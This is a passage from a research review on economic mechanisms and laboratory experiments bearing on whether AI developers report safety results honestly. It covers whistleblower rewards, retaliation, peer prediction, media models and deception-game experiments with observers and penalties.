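With these numbers, this remedy requires the regulator to investigate companies without a report at least two-thirds as often as companies with one. If the developer lost 1 instead of 5 by firing the employee, the figure would rise to 91%, and reports would barely affect whom the regulator investigated. Noise therefore works best alongside laws that penalize retaliation. The regulator also has to leave half of its reports uninvestigated, which would be hard to defend after an accident that was predicted in one of them. It can still count those reports to learn how common violations are.

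Retaliation is a realistic threat. Beri and Baker found that 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers in their 30 cases suffered it, although they drew the cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers, who may not be typical.

### Why waiting for several accusers can backfire

To protect employees and guard against false reports, a regulator might act only when several people complain. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) argues that under that rule, a severe penalty can make the reports almost worthless.

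Suppose two employees work on different products, and the regulator imposes a very large penalty if both report a false safety claim. A developer that has lied about one product has a strong reason not to lie about the other, since a second report would trigger the penalty. An employee who sees a lie can therefore infer that the colleague has probably seen nothing and won't report. A lone report would bring retaliation without a penalty for the developer, so the employee keeps quiet. The reports that do arrive come largely from people with other motives, and the developer can lie fairly safely.

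Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, trace the problem to courts that add up accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence, and then punish severely. One of their remedies is a smaller penalty. In the deterrence condition, a larger penalty L makes up for a smaller q, but here the larger penalty makes q small.

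### Flags against honest developers

Rewards that persuade employees to report true violations also give them a reason to report false ones. Beri and Baker, drawing on the legal economist Yehonatan Givati, argue that the number of false reports matters less than how likely they are to succeed, because a company that expects to be punished whether or not it follows the rules has little reason to follow them.

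The obvious remedy for false flags is to fine reporters whose flags fail. Suppose a successful flag is worth 10 to the reporter, either because it earns a reward or because it delays a competitor's release. If a false flag succeeds 20% of the time, a fine of 2.5 removes the incentive to file it, because the expected gain (0.2 × 10) equals the expected fine (0.8 × 2.5). An honest employee with incomplete evidence might succeed 60% of the time and would still report at any fine below 15, so the regulator could set the fine anywhere between 2.5 and 15.

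Retaliation can leave no fine that deters the rival from false reports without also silencing the employee. If the employee expects to lose 5 to retaliation, they gain from reporting only if the fine is below 2.5. The rival doesn't fear retaliation, and a fine that low won't deter it. The regulator would do better to spend money on telling true reports from false ones. If it cut the success rate of false reports from 20% to 5%, a fine of about 0.5 would deter the rival.

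### An expert, a quack and a judge

Sometimes a regulator hears two conflicting accounts and can't fully check either. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a judge who must pick one of two speakers. One is an expert who knows the truth, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. Both speakers know which is which, but the judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. Each speaker wants only to be picked, and the judge wants only to pick the expert.

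Suppose the judge has her own estimate on the earlier hazard scale of 0 to 100, and it is off by at most 10 points. The two speakers each name a number at the same time. She can tell who the expert is if only one number is within 10 points of her estimate, but not if both are.

Suppose the judge tossed a coin whenever both numbers were plausible. The quack would then stay between 20 and 80, because a guess there has a 20% chance of landing close enough to her estimate, while a guess of 0 or 100 has only a 10% chance. But then any number outside that range must come from the expert, so the judge should believe it instead of tossing a coin.

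In Hörner and Onuchic's solution, the judge favours the more extreme number when both are plausible. In one version of the rule, she picks it about half the time when both numbers are near the middle of the scale, and 93% of the time when one is at the end. This exactly offsets the advantage of a moderate guess, so the quack is willing to guess anywhere on the scale. The expert does best by telling the truth, because a false number can only reduce the expert's chance of being picked.

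If the judge's estimate is at most 10 points off, she picks the expert about 91% of the time. The figure falls to 79% if she can be 25 points off and to 67% if she can be 50 points off. As long as she has to pick someone, neither a longer debate nor a different selection rule would improve on this. If she could refuse to choose, and could commit to a rule in advance, she could find out for certain who the expert was, because both speakers know.

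The expert still tells the truth if the quack knows something, provided the quack's information is only a degraded version of the expert's. The expert also tells the truth if the judge trusts one speaker more from the start, although a quack with the better reputation avoids extreme guesses. For example, if the judge thinks one speaker is twice as likely as the other to be the expert, and her estimate can be off by 25 points, that speaker guesses only between 25 and 75 when it is the quack.

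Truth-telling is much harder to sustain when speakers value their reputation for its own sake. In the earlier models that Hörner and Onuchic review, a speaker who gains directly from seeming competent slants its report towards what the listener already believes. An evaluator that depends on a regulator's good opinion would be tempted to do the same.

For AI regulation, the model's most doubtful assumption is that neither speaker cares what the judge concludes about the hazard. A developer cares a great deal, and it usually knows more than its critics. A regulator looking for the expert would therefore tend to choose the developer, which would then have reason to give a low estimate of the hazard. The model better fits a choice between two outside evaluators who don't gain from the release.

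### Paying reporters according to each other's answers

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant for cases where nobody can check the reports. The regulator asks several people about the same thing and pays each according to how their answer relates to someone else's.

Suppose 30% of systems are unsafe, and two testers examine a system independently. Each finds a problem in half of the unsafe systems and wrongly finds one in 5% of the safe systems. A tester who has found a problem should expect a 41% chance that the other has too. If the regulator paid testers simply for agreeing with each other, that tester would do better to report that the system is fine.

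The regulator can fix this by paying more for agreement on the rarer answer, for example 5 if both report a problem and 1 if both say "fine". Each tester then expects to earn more by being honest, if the other tester is honest. A tester who has found a problem expects about 2.1 from reporting it and 0.6 from hiding it. A tester who has found nothing expects 0.87 from saying so and 0.66 from inventing a problem.

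To set these payments, the regulator has to know roughly how often problems occur and how often testers find them. The testers have to look at the same thing, reach their findings separately, and have no other stake in the answer.

Collusion easily defeats the scheme. Honest testers earn about 1.09 each on average, but two who agree to always report a problem earn 5 each. Two who agree to always say "fine" earn 1 each, so a developer could buy a permanent clean record by paying each tester a little over 0.09 per system.

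Peer prediction also works badly when only one insider knows the truth. If one employee has seen the record of a suppressed test and the other reporters, who haven't, say "fine", the scheme pays the employee 1 for agreeing with them and nothing for telling the truth. This gives people a reason to withhold the rarest information, which is often the most valuable to a regulator.

### When honesty makes checking unprofitable

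Reporters who earn their living by exposing lies can't profit from checking claims once everyone is honest. The benefits agency had to commit to its audits because of the same problem, which game theorists call an inspection game. Suppose a reporter pays 1 to check a "safe" claim, always discovers a lie if there is one, and earns 10 for each discovery. Checking breaks even when one claim in ten is false. In equilibrium, 10% of "safe" claims are false, because the reporter would check nothing if lies were rarer and everything if they were more common. In the worked example, this means about 26% of developers with unsafe systems lie.

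The reporter checks just enough claims to meet the deterrence condition, which is half of them if V = 10 and L = 10. Raising the penalty L to 90 reduces checking to one claim in ten, but lying stays just as common because it depends only on the reporter's costs and rewards. The tougher penalty makes the public worse off, because the regulator still trusts claims that nobody has flagged, and the share of all systems that are unsafe and get released rises from about 3.9% to 7%.

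Tying the reward to the penalty avoids this. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty. US financial regulators give their whistleblowers 10% to 30%. If the reporter received 20% of a penalty of 90, the reward would be 18 and false claims would fall to about 5.6% of the total. A regulator can also make checking cheaper, for instance by requiring developers to give reporters access.

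### Two models of news media

Two overlapping groups of researchers have modelled media reporting on AI developers. Both use evolutionary game theory, in which members of a population tend to copy strategies that have done well. Developers in these models choose whether to make their products safe but make no claims about them, so the results are about safe development and bear only indirectly on honesty.

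*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents the simpler model. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product and pays 0.1 extra to make it safe. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free news source that is right 50% of the time, or pay 0.1 for one that is right 90% of the time.

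If every user followed the better source, safety would pay for developers as long as

$$(2a-1)\times 0.4 > c,$$

where a is the source's accuracy and c is the extra cost of safety. At a cost of 0.1 the source has to be right more than 62.5% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 75%. The simulations are stricter because not everyone follows that source. With 90% accuracy, the formula allows safety to cost up to 0.32, but cooperation broke down at about 0.25. It also broke down when the better source cost users more than about 0.35.

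Even below these thresholds, the share of safe developers did not stabilize. Once more than about 82% of developers are safe, users do better under these payoffs by adopting everything than by paying for news. Users drop the better source, developers start cutting corners, and good reporting becomes worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that this cycle could continue indefinitely, but that 38.6% of starting points led to a collapse in which every developer was unsafe and no user adopted anything. In simulations of smaller populations, where individuals occasionally try a new strategy at random, the collapse was not permanent.

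Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assumed all of these values and did not measure how accurate AI journalism is or what readers would pay for it. In their model, news sources make random mistakes but have no bias, and each user follows at most one. Only the person who uses the product can be harmed, so the model leaves out attacks on third parties.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators and let commentators decide whether to investigate. Investigation costs a commentator c_I and guarantees a correct recommendation. A correct recommendation earns b_I in reputation and a wrong one costs c_w. Commentators who don't investigate are wrong with probability p_w. If users follow their recommendations, commentators investigate when

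$$c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w).$$

If this holds and safety costs a developer less than it earns from adoption, then it is stable for commentators to investigate, users to trust and developers to be safe, even if regulators do nothing. Suppose guesses are wrong half the time and an error costs 1. If investigating costs 0.5, commentators do it as long as being right brings any reputational benefit. If it costs 5, the benefit has to exceed 9.

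This model has no inspection problem because the share of unsafe developers doesn't appear in the condition. It doesn't appear because the model treats a lazy commentator's error rate as fixed. But if nearly all developers were safe, a commentator could call every product safe without investigating and almost always be right. The stable state probably depends a good deal on the assumption of a fixed error rate.

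Balabanova and colleagues also consider commentators who investigate regulators instead of developers. In that case, safe development with active regulators can be stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety and regulators gain more from public adoption of AI than they spend on enforcement. When commentators investigate developers directly, regulators have no reason to spend anything on enforcement.

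The group also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles in a single round, with a prompt that listed the payoffs for every combination of choices. The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. Those playing regulators mostly chose not to regulate. This matches the theory for commentators who watch developers, but not for commentators who watch regulators. The simulation tests how two older models respond to payoffs they are given, so it gives little evidence about what would make a newspaper investigate an AI company.

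## Laboratory experiments in which lies can be exposed

In most of the models so far, senders lie whenever they benefit from it. Experimenters can test this assumption because they set the payoffs and know which messages are false. The participants typically play for a few dollars or euros, so the results are better evidence of how individuals react to exposure than of what a company would do with a major release at stake.

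### Honesty when nobody can expose a lie

Many of these experiments build on a game that Uri Gneezy introduced in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). The sender sees two ways of dividing some money, which the receiver can't see, and tells the receiver which of the two pays the receiver more. The receiver then picks one. A selfish sender who expects the receiver to believe the message will always lie. Many of Gneezy's senders did not, according to the figures that Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) give in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*:

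| Version | Sender / receiver if the receiver believes the truth | Sender / receiver if the receiver believes the lie | Senders who lied | Dictators who took the larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, small harm | $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 36% | 66% |
| Small gain, large harm | $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | 17% | 42% |
| Large gain, large harm | $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 52% | 91% |

The "dictators" in the last column chose the division without sending a message. Gneezy carried out their choices 80% of the time, because receivers in the main game followed about 80% of messages. Dictators and senders therefore faced similar consequences, but only senders had to lie to get the larger amount. If the groups were otherwise alike, between 43% and 60% of the people who would have taken the money refused to lie for it.

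This is evidence of lie aversion, which would explain why people are more honest than cheap-talk models predict. The evidence may overstate the aversion, because a sender who expects not to be believed can mislead the receiver by telling the truth. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024) give the example of a goalkeeper who signals the side he really will dive to.

People's aversion to lying also grows with the harm a lie does. When the sender stood to gain $1, lying fell by half as the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10. Lying then tripled when the sender's gain also rose to $10.

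Battigalli and colleagues explain this pattern by guilt, which they define as discomfort at leaving someone with less than that person expected. Let D(x) be the disappointment that the sender expects in a receiver who gets x dollars. If the truth would have brought the receiver y dollars and the lie brings 5, the sender lies only if their sensitivity to guilt is below

$$\frac{\text{sender's gain}}{D(5)-D(y)}.$$

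This threshold is lowest in the second version, where a gain of $1 causes a large disappointment. It is highest in the third, where the gain is ten times that of the first version but the disappointment is less than ten times as large. Each further dollar lost adds less disappointment when some receivers never expected that much. Gneezy's lying rates follow the same order. Guilt alone does not explain why dictators took the money more often than senders lied for it, so Battigalli and colleagues accept that some people also dislike lying itself.

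Someone who dislikes lying is reluctant to lie to any audience, whereas someone motivated by guilt is less reluctant when the audience doesn't expect the truth. Battigalli and colleagues cite the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who wrote that he never lied outside poker but saw lying to an opponent about a finished hand as part of the game. If everyone at an AI developer assumes that regulators discount what companies tell them, guilt will do little to stop the developer from lying in its system cards.

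A developer's account is also the work of a group. In an experiment by Kocher, people lied more when they decided in a group, even if the other members gained nothing from the lie. The increase came mainly from discussion, in which members exchanged more arguments for lying than for honesty.

### An observer who can warn the receiver

Van de Ven and Villeval (2015), in *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, added an observer to Gneezy's game to see whether scrutiny makes senders more honest. They recruited 570 students in Lyon and had each group of three play once. If the receiver picked the option that paid the receiver more, the sender got €5, the observer €6 and the receiver €15. If the receiver picked the other option, the sender got €15, the observer €7 and the receiver €4, so the observer gained €1 from a successful lie.

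In the baseline version, the observer saw the message but could do nothing about it. In the version called Snitch, the observer could tell the receiver that the message was false and name the better option. Before seeing the message, observers had to decide whether they would do this. They could not flag a truthful message, and senders never found out whether they had been flagged.

Sixteen of the 31 observers (52%) were willing to flag a lie, although a successful flag would cost them €1. Yet 18 of the 31 senders lied (58%), compared with 14 of 31 in the baseline (45%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

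The samples were small. Van de Ven and Villeval calculated that, even at the lenient 10% significance level, they had about an 82% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points and a 67% chance of detecting one of 25 points. A rough 95% interval for the effect of exposure, based on their figures, runs from a 12-point fall in lying to a 38-point rise. A modest deterrent effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

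One reason to expect little deterrence, according to the theory, is that the observers could block a lie but not punish it. In the earlier worked example, a reporter who caught half of all lies deterred nobody unless there was a penalty. In the baseline, receivers followed 74% of messages, so a lie earned the sender about €4.80 more than the truth on average. In Snitch, receivers followed 80% of the messages that arrived without a flag. Even if every receiver who got a flag acted on it, a lie would still have earned about €1.90 more than the truth. That is about 60% less than in the baseline, but a selfish sender who knew these rates would still have lied.

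The senders, however, did not know these rates and were more pessimistic. On average, they expected 43% of observers to flag a lie and 54% of receivers to follow an unflagged message. Under those expectations, a lie would have a 31% chance of earning €15, while a truthful message would have a 46% chance because the receiver might disbelieve it. Senders who acted on the average expectation should have become more honest.

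The unexpected lies came from senders whose stated expectations made lying unprofitable. In Snitch, 11 of the 20 senders with such expectations lied, compared with 4 of 15 in the baseline. Van de Ven and Villeval speculate that the senders wanted to leave the decision to the observer, which they could do only by lying.

There may be a simpler explanation. Without flags, lying pays if the sender thinks the receiver is at least 50% likely to follow the message. If the sender also expects a 43% chance of a flag, that threshold rises to about 64%. The researchers would therefore classify lying as profitable for a sender who expected 55% of receivers to follow in the baseline, but as unprofitable for the same sender in Snitch. If senders formed these expectations but ignored the flag when they chose a message, the group for whom lying was unprofitable would contain more liars in Snitch even though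 nobody's behaviour had changed.

### When the observer knows who is lying

Van de Ven and Villeval also tested whether shame would keep senders honest. In one version, each sender had to stand up so that the observer could see who they were, and 17 of 36 lied (47%). In another, the sender and observer could chat online for three minutes beforehand, and 13 of 31 lied (42%). Neither rate differed significantly from the baseline.

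The chats may explain why the observers had so little effect. Hardly anyone raised a moral objection, and in 19 of the 29 chats the players discussed whether the receiver would believe the message. One pair agreed to send the truth so they could feel honest, but hoped the receiver would do the opposite. Only one of the ten senders who asked their observer for advice lied, but most of the ten expected the truth to pay better.

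A follow-up experiment largely removed the incentive to mislead by telling the truth. The players now had ten options, only one of which paid the sender €15, so a receiver who distrusted a truthful message was unlikely to choose that option by chance. Senders again stood up in front of their observers, who could not flag anything, and the lying rate was 84%.

In another version of the follow-up, the observer's interests conflicted with the sender's. A successful lie cost the observer €8, but 83% of senders still lied. Van de Ven and Villeval conclude that even the presence of a victim did not deter people from lying.

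That comparison has a flaw, because the researchers kept the group's total earnings constant. When they raised the observer's loss from a lie, they also cut the receiver's loss from €11 to €2. Gneezy's senders lied more when lies did less harm to the receiver, so this change could have hidden any effect of shame about hurting the observer. The follow-up also tested only whether the observer's presence mattered, so it does not show what senders would do if an observer with opposing interests could flag their lies, which is closer to the position of a rival company or a critical journalist.

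Van de Ven and Villeval suggest, among other explanations for their results, that senders felt their lies were justified. Honesty left them with €5 while the receiver got €15, and no option split the money more equally. The observers knew the amounts and might have sympathized. This explanation fits Snitch less well than the version in which senders stood up, because in Snitch the flag went to a receiver who didn't know the amounts and had no reason to sympathize.

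Another explanation is that senders could excuse a lie by telling themselves that the receiver would probably do the opposite of what they said. The ten-option game made that excuse much harder, but lying became more common. A third explanation is that senders felt less responsible because the receiver made the final choice. This can't be the whole explanation, since senders did respond to exposure in other experiments where the receiver made the final choice.

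It is also possible that being watched by anyone makes people more honest, in which case the baseline already included part of the effect. Gneezy's senders had a similar amount at stake and no observer, and 52% of them lied, compared with 45% in Lyon. The gap is small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The senders in Lyon had to send a message, but an AI developer can leave a result out. Van de Ven and Villeval suggest that observers might condemn lies more if senders could have stayed silent. If so, exposure could make developers' statements more accurate but also encourage developers to say less.

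### Reports that reach the next receiver

A flag in Snitch could make only one lie fail, because the sender played once, under a number, and nobody the sender dealt with later would hear about the flag. *Deception and reputation* (Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego, 2019) tested a different arrangement, in which senders played repeatedly and reports about their past behaviour went to the receivers they would meet next. The same researchers had earlier studied disclosure after the fact in *Reducing deception through subsequent transparency* (2012).

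In one version, a computer produced the reports in a standard format, and in the other, the receivers wrote them, much as customers write reviews. Senders deceived significantly less often in both versions than in a baseline without reports, and the computer's reports reduced deception more. In an earlier version of the paper, *An experimental test of reporting systems for deception* (2017), the computer's reports reduced deception under every set of payoffs tested, but the effect of the receivers' reports was marginal under some.

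The written reports did less because many of them were missing or deficient, and senders anticipated this. The arithmetic of deterrence is also harsher here than in Snitch. A report to the next receiver comes too late to stop the current lie, so the sender keeps the gain V and loses only future trust. If a report follows a lie with probability q and costs the sender L in later rounds, honesty pays only if

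$$qL \ge V.$$

With V = 10 and a report after every lie, the sender has to lose at least 10 in later rounds. If half the reports are missing, the loss has to be at least 20. A blank record is also hard for the next receiver to interpret, because it may mean that the sender was honest or that nobody wrote a report.

Receivers at first trusted the written reports more than the computer's, although the computer's were more reliable. Customers judging AI systems could make a similar mistake by giving more weight to one vivid account from a user or former employee than to a dull but complete incident log.

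Some people will report without a reward, so the lack of one does not fully explain missing reports. In *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter* (2015), Kamei and Putterman found that most players who cooperated were willing to pay to report a partner who had not, despite gaining nothing material from it. Over half of the observers in Lyon were also willing to give up €1 to report. That may be enough to expose a serious betrayal, but if a reporting system relies on goodwill, some betrayals will still go unreported, and senders can learn to expect this.

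Another weakness of reputation is that a sender can build it up in order to exploit it. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, had senders and receivers play 20 rounds, one of which counted more than the others. After each round, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. Some senders were computers that always told the truth, while the human senders gained when receivers made mistakes. Many of the human senders told the truth until the important round and then lied.

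If a developer behaved like these senders, its accurate accounts of minor models would give little reason to trust its account of the model its market position depends on. A regulator that checked every release equally would then give no extra scrutiny to the release the developer was most tempted to lie about.

### Colleagues who can report each other

Unlike outside observers, employees have to go on working with the people they report. Reuben and Stephenson (2013) studied this in *Nobody likes a rat* with 192 students, whom they divided into societies of 12 and then into groups of three. In each of nine rounds, every player drew a random amount, stated an amount, and received whatever they had stated. Group members then saw each other's true and stated amounts.

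Any member could report the group for lying. If at least one did, everyone in the group who had overstated their amount paid a fine of three times the overstatement. Members earned nothing by reporting and lost no money from the lies, so a selfish player had no reason to report.

A player who overstated by 100 points therefore gained 100 if nobody reported the lie. If somebody did, the player kept the extra 100 but lost 300, and so finished 200 points behind an honest player. Lying raised a player's expected score only if the chance of a report was below one in three, the same threshold that the earlier deterrence condition gives for V = 100 and L = 200.

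In one version, a computer moved some players to new groups at random after every three rounds. Players who saw a colleague lie reported it only 32% of the time, but most liars had two colleagues. If each colleague reported independently at that rate, 54% of lies would lead to a fine. Reuben and Stephenson found that 56% did, so a liar who overstated by 100 points lost 68 points on average. A reporting system can apparently work even if most people who see a lie keep quiet, provided that several people see it. Players in this version stated their true amounts 62% of the time.

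Players were much more likely to report large lies than small ones, and they rarely reported others in rounds when they had lied themselves, because they would have had to pay a fine too. By analogy, colleagues may be more likely to expose an invented safety result than a slightly flattering choice of benchmark, and an employee who helped write a misleading system card may be reluctant to report it.

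In the other version, groups chose their own members. A player who had left a group could join another only if all its members agreed. Those members could see the candidate's average stated earnings and whether the candidate had reported anyone or paid a fine for lying. Under these rules, only 24% of lies led to a fine. Overstating by 100 points now earned the liar an average of 28 points, and players stated their true amounts only 42% of the time.

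Voters rejected candidates 70% of the time if the candidates had reported someone, and 48% of the time if they had not. Liars had an obvious motive, because in a group of two they could each claim 225 points per round if neither ever reported the other, whereas an honest player in a group of three could expect only 150. More surprisingly, players who had not lied in the previous rounds also tended to reject reporters. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that these players knew they might be tempted to lie later and did not want to be reported.

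Apparent dishonesty did not hurt a candidate's chances. Voters rejected 30% of candidates whose stated earnings were suspiciously high, compared with 67% of the others. From the first three rounds, before any vote, lying was also more common in groups that could choose their members. Players seem to have expected these groups to have fewer reporters.

### What made exposure work

Only Behnk and colleagues directly showed that third-party reports made senders more honest, because they compared senders with and without reports. Reuben and Stephenson did not run a version without reporting. They found that lying was unprofitable when players could not choose their colleagues and more common when they could, which suggests that reports reduced lying but does not show by how much.

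Reputation is the most likely reason why exposure worked for Behnk and colleagues but not in Lyon, because an exposed lie could hurt the sender in later rounds. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two experiments also differed in whether senders could learn from experience and whether the reporter was a computer, a deceived receiver or someone who gained from the lie. A cleaner test would repeat the Snitch game with the same observers and vary only whether the sender's next receiver could see the flag.

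AI developers' situation is more like the repeated game than Snitch, because a flag can follow a developer from one release to the next, as long as someone raises it publicly and later customers can find it. A finding kept confidential by an evaluator's contract helps the public little more than an unwritten report helped the next receiver.

The completeness of the reports matters separately from how much an exposed sender loses. In Behnk and colleagues' experiment, a computer filed the reports, so reporting did not depend on anyone's motivation or relationship with the sender. The closest equivalent for AI developers would be an automatic record that the developer could not edit, such as a log of every safety test the developer had started. Such a log would show that a result was missing from a system card, though someone would still have to judge whether the omission was misleading.

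The experiments are less informative about reporters who make mistakes or act in bad faith. Neither the observers in Snitch nor the colleagues in Reuben and Stephenson's groups could report an honest player, so both experiments tested exposure under unusually favourable conditions. If false reports had been possible, honest players would have had even more reason to keep reporters out of their groups.

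Reuben and Stephenson's voting result is a reason not to let developers choose their own evaluators. Even a developer with nothing to hide now might prefer an evaluator that would stay quiet about a future problem. But the honest players in the experiment had nobody outside the group to convince, so they could gain nothing from accepting someone known for reporting lies. A developer with a safe system may want a strict evaluator to help persuade a sceptical regulator, but only if the regulator can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones and gives less weight to approval from the lenient ones.

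## Laboratory experiments with penalties and partial checks

The observers in Lyon could expose a lie but could not punish the sender. In *Punishing liars*, Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018) let receivers punish liars severely and varied the chance that a lie would be exposed. Honesty rose with that chance, as the deterrence condition implies, but not steadily.

### A severe penalty that costs the punisher nothing

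In this game the sender sees what three options pay, and the receiver doesn't. Two of the options come from Gneezy's game, with euros in place of dollars, and the third pays both players only €3. The sender sends the receiver a message saying which option will earn her the most. If she accepts the message, both players get what that option pays. If she rejects it, a computer picks one of the other two at random. Each pair played once, but senders chose a message for each of Gneezy's three sets of payoffs before the computer picked the set that counted.

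After accepting a false message, a receiver had a 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% chance of seeing the full payoffs, depending on the version, and both players knew the probability. If she saw them, she could cut the sender's earnings to €2, at no cost or gain to herself. She could not punish an honest sender, or a liar whose message she had rejected. Each version had 30 or 32 senders. For comparison, Behnk and colleagues reused data on 72 senders from an earlier experiment, in which receivers always saw the payoffs but could not punish.

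| Chance of detection | Honest: small gain, small harm | Honest: small gain, large harm | Honest: large gain, large harm | Messages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no punishment | 31% | 38% | 14% | 33% |
| 100% | 87% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 88% | 78% | 66% | 78% |
| 25% | 57% | 40% | 23% | 70% |
| 10% | 77% | 67% | 27% | 63% |

(The figures for 25% and 10% detection follow from the paper's regression estimates.)

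The threat of punishment made senders far more honest when receivers always found out about lies, and cutting the chance of detection to 50% made almost no difference. An earlier version of the study, *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game*, compared the senders who faced a 50% chance of detection with others who faced the same chance but no penalty. Those who could be punished were again much more honest, so the penalty had an effect beyond that of detection alone.

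Money alone can't explain this much honesty. When the receiver accepted the message, a lie for the small gain earned €1 more than the truth if it went unpunished and €3 less if the receiver punished it, so lying stops paying once the chance of punishment reaches 25%. A lie for the large gain earned €10 more or €3 less, which raises the threshold to 77%. Honest senders also earned more than liars when the receiver rejected their message, which lowers the thresholds to about 20% and 60% if 70% of receivers accept. At 50% detection, two-thirds of senders told the truth, although a lie for the large gain would have earned about €7.50 on average, compared with €5.90 for the truth, even if receivers had punished every lie they detected.

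Receivers punished only 7 of the 15 lies they could have punished. Behnk and colleagues suggest that many receivers felt uncomfortable imposing such a harsh penalty, and senders do not seem to have expected this leniency.

Without punishment, some senders also tried a subtler trick. They recommended the option that paid each player €3, and in 42 of 49 cases they expected the receiver to reject it, which would give the sender one of the two better options. Hardly anyone tried this once receivers could punish.

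### The dip at 25%

When the gain was small, a 10% chance of detection seems to have deterred more lies than a 25% chance. Behnk and colleagues conclude that moderate monitoring works less well than either high or very low monitoring. They base this on finding that honesty was significantly lower at 25% than under certain detection for all three sets of payoffs, but at 10% only for the large gain.

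The paper includes no direct test of 25% against 10%. The two differ by six senders out of 30 in the first column of the table, eight in the second and one in the third. A standard test gives p-values of about 0.10, 0.04 and 0.77. These results are not independent, because the same people made all three choices. Each version also ran in only two sessions, so one unusual session could have produced the dip.

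The paper's two explanations don't account for the dip either. The first is that senders dreaded punishment itself, apart from the lost money, so the mere possibility of it kept them honest, but that would predict similar honesty at all four detection rates. The second is that people give small probabilities too much weight, which might make 10% feel like 20% but shouldn't make it feel more threatening than 25%. The dip also doesn't appear in what senders said about their own thinking. The share who said they had thought a good deal about punishment fell with each drop in the detection rate, from 77% to 72%, 47% and 40%.

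More likely, honesty differs between the two lowest detection rates only by chance, and it drops somewhere between 50% and 25% detection. Pooling the two lowest rates gives honesty of 67%, 53% and 25% for the three sets of payoffs, compared with 87%, 79% and 68% for the two highest. Behnk and colleagues infer that institutions could cut monitoring considerably without losing much honesty. Their results contradict this for large gains, and the experiment was too small to tell for small gains. In the first column, a rough 95% interval for the effect of cutting detection from 100% to 10% runs from a 29-point fall in honesty to a 9-point rise.

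Receivers trusted messages about equally at every detection rate. At the 25% rate, 70% of them accepted the message, although only 40% of messages were honest on average. They knew the detection rate, so they seem to have relied on the penalty without considering how rarely anyone could impose it. A law that sets heavy fines for AI developers but funds few checks could likewise raise public trust more than it raises honesty.

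### Why earlier experiments disagree

Earlier experiments had found mixed effects of punishment on lying. Behnk and colleagues compared the main ones and noticed that where punishment failed to reduce lying, the penalties were mostly mild or expensive to impose.

Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz (2007) had pairs play 50 rounds and swap roles. A receiver could wipe out the sender's earnings only by giving up all of her own. Receivers were more trusting when they had this power, but senders lied just as much. They found the same result in 2009, when senders could also pay to stay silent. Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl (2013) randomly assigned players to games with or without this kind of punishment and found no overall difference. When players could later choose their game, punishment increased honesty only among those who chose it and were willing to use it, and they may already have been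 unusually honest.

Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) tested a cheaper but milder punishment, in which a receiver could pay 10 to take 25 from a sender who had at least 100. It reduced the bias in senders' advice only if receivers knew from the start that the sender had a conflict of interest. Church and Kuang argue that a sanction becomes a real threat only when both sides know what the sender stands to gain. Earlier research had found that disclosing a conflict can make advisers more biased, apparently because they feel entitled to exaggerate, so disclosure and sanctions may work better together than separately. But disclosure can't be essential, because the severe penalty in Behnk's experiment worked even though receivers did not know the payoffs in advance.

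The pattern makes sense, because senders have little to fear from a punishment that receivers won't use or that barely hurts. But Behnk and colleagues did not vary the cost or severity of punishment in their own game. Their explanation comes from comparing experiments that also differed in the number of rounds, whether players swapped roles, and whether receivers could punish honest senders.

Erte Xiao (2013) gave a third party the power to punish, which makes her experiment especially relevant to auditors and whistleblowers. This enforcer could halve the sender's earnings at no cost. Senders lied less when receivers, before deciding what to do, saw whether the enforcer had punished the sender. The effect disappeared when receivers did not know about the punishment or when enforcers earned money by punishing.

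Xiao sees this as evidence that punishment works partly by communicating a social norm, which would explain why it needs an audience. Profit might also make punishment less effective for a simpler reason. Her enforcers could punish any sender, honest or not, so an enforcer who profited from punishing had a reason to punish everyone. If they do, honesty doesn't protect senders, and receivers learn nothing from the punishment. In a follow-up, Xiao and Fangfang Tan (2014) found that profitable punishment worked better if enforcers had to justify their decisions.

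Xiao's result suggests that paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty can eliminate the deterrent if false accusations earn as much as true ones. Paying only for reports that pass an independent review would more closely match the conditions of the follow-up experiment.

Erik Kimbrough and Jared Rubin (2013) tested a similar review in a repeated game in which players made promises and then decided whether to return money. A victim of deception could pay a fifth of their starting money to bring the case before a jury of other players. If the jury agreed, the deceiver had to pay what they owed and refund the victim's fee. If it didn't, the victim lost the fee. The jury reduced deception from the first rounds. Information about players' past behaviour took longer to have an effect, because reputations had to build up, but it strengthened the effect of the jury.

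### Punishing on uncertain evidence

*Extreme (and non-extreme) punishments in sender-receiver games with judicial error* (2023) describes an experiment in Taiwan in which receivers could punish senders but, unlike Behnk's receivers, could not be certain that the sender had lied. The sender knew a secret number (1, 3 or 5) and told the receiver what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 5. She earned most by matching the secret number, but in 80% of rounds the sender wanted her to choose a number two higher. Afterwards she saw a signal of the secret number that was sometimes too low, so an honest sender could appear to have exaggerated.

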